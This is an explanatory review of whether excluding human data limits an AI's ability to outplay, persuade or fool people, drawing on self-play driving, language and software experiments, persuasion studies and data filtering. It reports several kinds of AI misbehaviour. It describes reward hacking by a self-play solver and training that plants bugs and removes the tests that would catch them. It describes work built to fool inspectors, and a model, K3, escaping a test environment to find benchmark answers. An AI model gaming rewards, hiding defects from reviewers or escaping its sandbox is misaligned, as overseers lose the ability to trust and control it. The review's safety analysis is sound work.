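*Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025), by Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, describes GIGAFLOW, a driving program trained by large-scale self-play without any recordings of human driving. A single program controlled cars, cyclists and pedestrians. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that GIGAFLOW drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. It controlled everyone in that traffic, so the figure has the same weakness as the Hanabi scores. Cusumano-Towner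 and colleagues also reported that GIGAFLOW outperformed earlier programs in recorded scenes with human drivers, which is much better evidence that it can drive among people.

GIGAFLOW learned some human habits from the way its designers set up its training. They used nine separately tuned rewards and varied the training conditions to get natural and cautious driving, according to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for reaching a destination safely may learn to drive backwards or on the wrong side of the road. A designer who adds a reward for keeping to the correct side gives the program a human convention without using human driving data.

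*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW, with a view to eventually driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but its programs did not perform as well. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Researchers are still developing methods that use no human examples. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, giving each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving. It also generates their starting positions, so it needs no recorded traffic.

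### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human data a self-taught driver needs. Their simulator uses 9-second scenes of real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each agent starts where a real road user was and tries to reach where that person ended up. It earns 1 point for arriving and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The agents trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

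To add human data, the researchers first trained a network, τ, to imitate expert human drivers in a small number of scenes. During self-play, they added a penalty to what the program π tries to minimise:

0.075 × average of D(τ, π), where D(τ, π) = Σ τ(a) × log(τ(a)/π(a)).

Here, D penalizes the program most for almost never doing what people often do. Diplodocus used the same measure with the two strategies swapped, which penalized it most for doing things that people almost never do. If people brake half the time in some situation and the program brakes 1% of the time, D is 1.61 in the order used here and 0.64 in Diplodocus's order.

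The main test ran each program in 10,000 new scenes where everyone else repeated their recorded movements. The program trained without human examples caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. With 10 minutes of human driving, the rate was 1.4%, and with 30 minutes it was 0.7%. The benefit levelled off after about half an hour, as three hours gave 0.6% and 30 hours gave 0.8%. SMART, a program that learned by imitation from the equivalent of 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

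The researchers also varied the number of recorded scenes, or maps, used in self-play. The table shows how often each program caused a collision with recorded road users across 200 scenes chosen for heavy interaction between vehicles.

| Maps used in self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
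| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

When maps are scarce, adding maps helps far more than adding human driving data. Without any human examples, going from 10 maps to 10,000 cut the collision rate by a factor of 11, while adding half an hour of human driving data to 10 maps cut it by a quarter. With 1,000 maps, the human data made only a modest difference. Beyond 10,000, extra maps stopped helping the program that had no human examples, and the half hour of human data cut the remaining collisions by almost half. Practice on varied maps teaches a program to drive, and a little human data then corrects habits that remain after practice with copies of itself.

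Three hours of driving gave worse results than 30 minutes in every row. The imitator trained on three hours predicted human actions better, so the program probably did not need detailed knowledge of people. Chance may also have played a part. The researchers ran each program ten times in each of the 200 scenes, and their margins of error, about half a point in the bottom rows, match what 2,000 independent tests would give. Runs of the same scene are not independent, so the true margins are wider. The result from the 10,000 scenes is more reliable. The program without human examples had 213 collisions, and one of the programs with them had 62.

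Human data helped most when the other drivers were recordings of people, which suggests that the programs learned something about people in particular. When the other cars instead followed a simple rule for keeping a safe distance, the program trained on 50,000 maps without human examples caused collisions in 3.8% of the difficult scenes. The rate was 2.8% with 30 minutes of human driving and 3.6% with three hours. With 10,000 maps, 30 minutes of human driving brought no improvement.

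Human examples taught the program, among other things, to hurry less. Without them, it reached its destination in an average of 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 with them. The reward was worth more the sooner it came, so the program without human data hurried through narrow gaps. Of the collisions it caused, 23.3% changed its speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2.0% for the version with human data. A designer could probably have reduced the hurry by changing the reward, which suggests that the human data partly substituted for a better description of the task. The program also left the road slightly more often with human data, in 1.4% of the main test's scenes with 30 minutes of human driving and 0.6% without.

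The column without human driving still includes some human information. Each map contains the positions and destinations of real road users, and 50,000 maps come from 125 hours of traffic. A program can learn from this which side of the road people use, even without data on how they drive.

The recorded road users also can't react. They don't brake when a car cuts in, as most people would, so the test may exaggerate the danger of the hurried program. It may also miss problems that appear only when both sides respond to each other. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how well their results would carry over to real roads.

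Half an hour of driving data, or 200 scenes, is probably enough for common habits but too little for rare ones. If a certain kind of junction appears in one scene in a hundred, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 scenes includes it. With 10 minutes of data, the chance is 51%. Hanabi players use many techniques that apply only in particular situations, which may be why a few thousand games have not been enough for Hanabi.

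For claim A, the effect of excluding human data on cooperation depends on how many arbitrary habits the task involves. Overcooked involves few, and varied artificial partners made up for the missing data. Driving involves more, but half an hour of examples corrected most of the difference. A developer who hoped that a program would be a bad partner for people could therefore lose much of that protection if a very small amount of human data leaked, unless the task depended on conventions as elaborate as those Hanabi players use.

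## From games to an AI restricted to science or engineering

The game results count against the safety proposal only if an AI trained on science or engineering could become good at contests in roughly the same way the game programs did.

1. Programs trained without human data have outplayed the best people in some contests.
2. The contests in which people would want protection from an AI are enough like those games that an AI could master them without human data.
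3. An AI trained on science or engineering would practise such contests, or pick up the skill some other way.
4. So leaving out human data would not stop a domain-restricted AI from outplaying people.

Results in two-player poker, Stratego, Generals.io and Go are good evidence for premise 1, but DORA's ordinary performance in seven-player Diplomacy limits that premise to contests a player can win without allies. Premises 2 and 3 are much less certain.

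### Contests that a machine can practise alone

The games had four features that made self-play work. Their rules never changed, a simulator could run them quickly and exactly, a machine could tell who had won, and every legal move came from a known list, however long. Real contests have these features to different degrees. Who or what responds to each move matters most. A simulator can reproduce the response of a machine or a physical object without any human data. If a person responds, the simulator has to contain a model of that person, so the developer has put back the human data that the proposal excluded.

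| Contest | What responds to each move | Can a machine keep score? | Can an AI practise without human data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a computer system | Software, and later the people defending it | Yes | Largely |
| A fight between drones | Physics and the other drone | Yes | Largely, if the simulated physics is accurate |
| Trading shares | Other traders, many of them people | Yes | Only against artificial traders |
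| Negotiating a contract | A person | Partly | No |
| Persuading an inspector to approve a design | A person | Yes | No |

Software is the field most like a game. A program responds to an input the same way no matter who sends it, so an AI could attack a copy millions of times and see at once which attacks worked. But the people who run the real program can still do things that the copy doesn't include, such as disconnecting the system from the network, just as KataGo's training didn't include actions outside the game.

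Negotiation is much further from a game. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers that seem unfair.

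Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sum is $10 and people accept an offer of $1 one time in five and an offer of $4 nine times in ten. Offering $1 then earns the proposer an average of $1.80, and offering $4 earns $5.40. A program that has practised only with copies of itself will offer $1 or less, because its copies always accept. More practice won't correct this, since the copies never learn to reject low offers.

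### Self-play that starts from human text

Several groups have tried to bring self-play to language and software, and some describe the result as training without data. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play two roles. It wrote requests as the challenger and answered each one several times as the solver, and a separate network called a reward model scored the answers. The solver learned to score well, and the challenger learned to write requests that lowered the solver's scores, so the requests became harder.

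Kuba and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. After self-play, its answers beat the original model's 40.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a version trained on a ready-made set of instructions. Against itself, the original model would win a third of the time and tie or lose the rest. Self-play therefore replaced a set of practice questions, but not the human text from which the model had learned English and everything else it knew.

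The training also needed that text, because a penalty for straying from the original model stopped the challenger from writing meaningless strings. Even so, some runs degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped, because those answers scored well. A Go program can't win by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, but open-ended language tasks are scored by another network, whose weaknesses the solver can exploit.

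Software offers a better referee, because a computer can run the code. Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to play against itself in real software projects. In one role, the model deletes or reverts code so that something breaks, then removes the tests that would reveal the damage. In the other, it receives the broken project along with the removed tests and tries to repair it. If a share *s* of the repair attempts succeeds, the role that planted the bug earns

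1 − 1.8*s*,

provided that at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails. If all succeed or all fail, it earns −0.8. A bug that one attempt in eight repairs therefore earns 0.775, and a bug that four in eight repair earns 0.1, so the training favours bugs that are hard but not impossible to fix.

The trained model solved 10.4 percentage points more of the 500 real software faults in SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8 points more in a harder set. It also stayed ahead of a version trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. This is evidence against the idea that software agents need human-written tasks. But the model had learned from human text and code before self-play, and people had written the projects it practised on. When Wei and colleagues only asked it to plant bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes. The best results came when it could also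 undo past changes using each project's recorded history, which is human data under the definition used here.

They argue that self-play without outside input can't teach a model anything beyond the rules and what it already knows. A person alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language but would never discover what real software contains. How much this limits a domain-restricted AI therefore depends heavily on the subject. The rules of Go determine everything about Go, and axioms determine a great deal of mathematics. But no set of rules that fits in a simulator gives the properties of every alloy, so a materials AI would need measurements, and an engineering AI would probably need examples of things people have built.

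This kind of self-play also lacks the guarantee that helped in two-player zero-sum games. Wei and colleagues show that the role that plants bugs can earn its best reward while the other role learns nothing. For example, it could write a test that passes at random one time in five, or keep to one narrow kind of problem, such as multiplying ever longer numbers. They recommend limiting self-play and tying it to a large, varied body of real code.

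### Opponents in scientific training

Premise 3 is doubtful because a system that proves theorems or predicts the properties of materials may never meet an opponent. Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces because the guesses helped it win. A theorem-prover is rewarded for valid proofs, and nothing in mathematics reacts to its choices, so its training gives it no reason to conceal a plan or expect a counter-move. It could therefore excel at its subject without learning how to handle an opponent.

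This protection weakens as the system becomes more capable. Game theory is mathematics, so a strong theorem-prover given the rules of a small game could calculate an equilibrium without ever having played. Stratego is too large for that, but Ataraxos needed only a week of self-play, and a system that could write and run programs might set up such training for itself. It would first need the rules, and real contests rarely have a complete set of rules.

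Developers may also train an AI against opponents without meaning to prepare it for conflict. Wei and colleagues designed their training to improve software repair, but half of it consists of breaking programs in ways that another agent will probably fail to fix, and removing the evidence. They acknowledge that this ability could be misused. A developer who wants a science AI to be a poor opponent would have to avoid this kind of training as well as human data, which fits Shah's advice to keep such a system from reasoning about agents at all.

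Wei and colleagues make one remark that favours the proposal. They suggest that a model that doesn't understand its own situation might fail to find the strategies that exploit its training, even if it were superintelligent, but they did not test this.

### Persuasion by models trained on human text

The evidence for claim B, that excluding human data limits an AI's ability to manipulate people, comes from models trained on human text. These models have become extremely persuasive, while no agent trained purely by self-play has persuaded anyone in words.

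In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, a person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers measured how far the rating moved in the persuader's direction compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours on research.

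| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

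The effects faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the shift the AI produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift the human persuaders produced was too small to detect.

Every AI model in these experiments had learned from human text, and the researchers did not vary the training data. The results therefore show what such models can do, but not how much of that ability they would lose without human data in their training. Training on human text also does not guarantee persuasiveness, since Cicero was trained on millions of human messages and was about half as persuasive as its human opponents.

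The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable factual claims, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, and the number of claims in a conversation closely tracked how persuasive it was. Human persuaders who relied on stories or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

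So the AI seems to have won by quickly producing many relevant claims, and it showed no sign of unusual insight into the person it was talking to. An AI trained only on mathematics would lack both the claims and the words to express them. An AI trained on engineering papers would have a vast number of claims about engineering, and the person it most needed to persuade might be an engineer deciding whether to approve its design.

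People in the experiments were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had made things up. Engineers may do better in their own field, but the experiments did not test this.

Exclusion might therefore protect people least in the subject the AI knows best. How the AI communicates could matter as much as what it has learned. A system that returns only a proof for a checking program, or a circuit for a test bench, can't overwhelm anyone with arguments. Limiting the length and speed of replies removed the AI's lead over people without changing its training, though the limited AI still persuaded as well as the coached debaters did.

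### Withholding a subject from a language model

Two projects have measured what happens when developers remove a technical subject from training. *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. Its strong filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. On the harder version of the knowledge test, in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

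O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The protection did not extend to information supplied later. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the dangerous subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attackers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

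Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried something similar with a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Maier (2026) summarises Moonshot's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model's ability to exploit software flaws had grown steadily as later training expanded, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. Its test gave the model the source code, a short hint and up to three attempts to take control of software such as the Linux kernel through a recently disclosed flaw.

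*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain over K3.

Filtering may have achieved so much less here because it came late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training, so whatever K3 learned about security from its original training was probably still there.

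The two tests also measured different things. Answering a question about a virus requires a particular fact, while breaking into a program relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Moonshot's figures don't show whether this overlap or the late start was the main problem. Earlier filtering would fix a late start, but if hacking is mostly programming applied to a new purpose, a developer can't remove hacking skill without damaging programming skill.

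If the second explanation is right, removing data about people would probably not remove an AI's strategic skill. The self-taught game programs already suggest that much of the skill needed to beat a person comes from general abilities to search, predict and plan.

### Removing knowledge of people

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering training data to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. They doubt that it works for general tendencies, such as a readiness to produce abusive text, which need no precise knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones.

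Knowledge of people includes both specific facts and general tendencies. A filter could remove most documents that mention a particular official's career or a company's approval procedure. But people's resentment of unfair offers, or their trust in someone who has helped them before, is evident in almost any text. An AI might need little more than such general tendencies to manipulate someone.

A developer could build a training set from material with no human author, such as simulated physics, instrument readings and machine-generated proofs, instead of filtering human data. In one respect this is easier than removing a technical topic, because nobody has to decide which documents belong to the topic, but it excludes almost everything people have written about science. AlphaGo Zero was trained this way. *Thoughts on Human Models* similarly suggests that an AI trained in an artificially generated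 virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

A less strict exclusion would allow technical material made by people, which would carry some information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry traces of their designers, especially if the puzzles were chosen to resemble practical problems. Theorems probably reveal little beyond which questions people find interesting. Staircases reveal the length of people's legs, and keyboards reveal the reach of their hands. Software reveals far more, because people explain themselves to other people in its comments, error messages and records of changes.

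How much a leak matters depends on what the system can learn from it. In the biology experiments, 300 million tokens of relevant text were not enough to restore the missing knowledge. In driving, half an hour of human examples removed most of the excess collisions. There are many facts about viruses, and a model has to encounter each one in its training data, whereas a few common driving habits appear in almost every scene. General human tendencies are probably more like the driving habits, so a system could learn a lot about people in general from a small leak, but almost nothing about a particular person.

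If the system meets people after training, it can learn about them from every request, correction and complaint, as Libratus learned from the professionals' bets. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, roughly the length of seven or eight novels. A system with that capacity and no prior knowledge of people could read several psychology textbooks in a single session, if someone supplied them or it found them. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment and went online to look for a benchmark's answers. Developers can restart a system from a saved copy after each task, as the 2015 FHI report proposed, but this doesn't limit what the system learns during the task. Developers who exclude human data from training therefore also need to control what the system can access afterwards.

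### Independent audits and the loss of usefulness

Even if claim A is false and a domain-restricted AI could outplay people, exclusion might still make its work easier to audit, because an AI without a human model can't aim for work that only looks good. In the transit example, where one design in five is good and every good design looks good, the share of good-looking designs that really are good is

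0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*),

where *q* is the share of bad designs that look good. With *q* at 0.1 the answer is 71%. It falls to 56% at 0.2, 33% at 0.5 and 22% at 0.9. A small leak is therefore expensive. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 costs 15 percentage points, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 costs 11. A developer who excludes most human data but not all of it may lose a large part of the benefit.

Self-play could also raise *q* without any human data. Software agents like those of Wei and colleagues practise producing work with hard-to-find defects, and human inspectors will miss some of the same defects that artificial inspectors miss. In their argument about audits, Kumar and Garrabrant assume that the pressure to fool inspectors comes mainly from a human model, but adversarial training could also create that pressure.

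Kumar and Garrabrant give another reason to exclude human data, unrelated to winning contests. A system that predicts people well has to represent beings that pursue goals, and it might end up with parts that pursue goals of their own. They consider the added risk small.

These benefits come with a loss of usefulness. The loss seems small when only a narrow subject is removed. The filtered biology models kept their general abilities, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Removing human data altogether may cause a larger loss. Kumar and Garrabrant suspect that copying aspects of human thought may be the best way to perform well on some tasks. The self-play experiments in language and software fit this suspicion, since even researchers trying to reduce their dependence on human data started from models that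 had learned from it.

A developer who left out all human material would probably be competitive only where a machine can check the answer, as in formal mathematics. Independent audits are least useful there, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof looks. Audits matter most for something like a transit system, where people have to judge the result, but an AI that knows nothing about passengers is badly placed to design one. The case for exclusion is strongest between these extremes, in work such as designing a bridge or a new alloy, where physical tests can catch most faults and human inspectors have to judge the rest.
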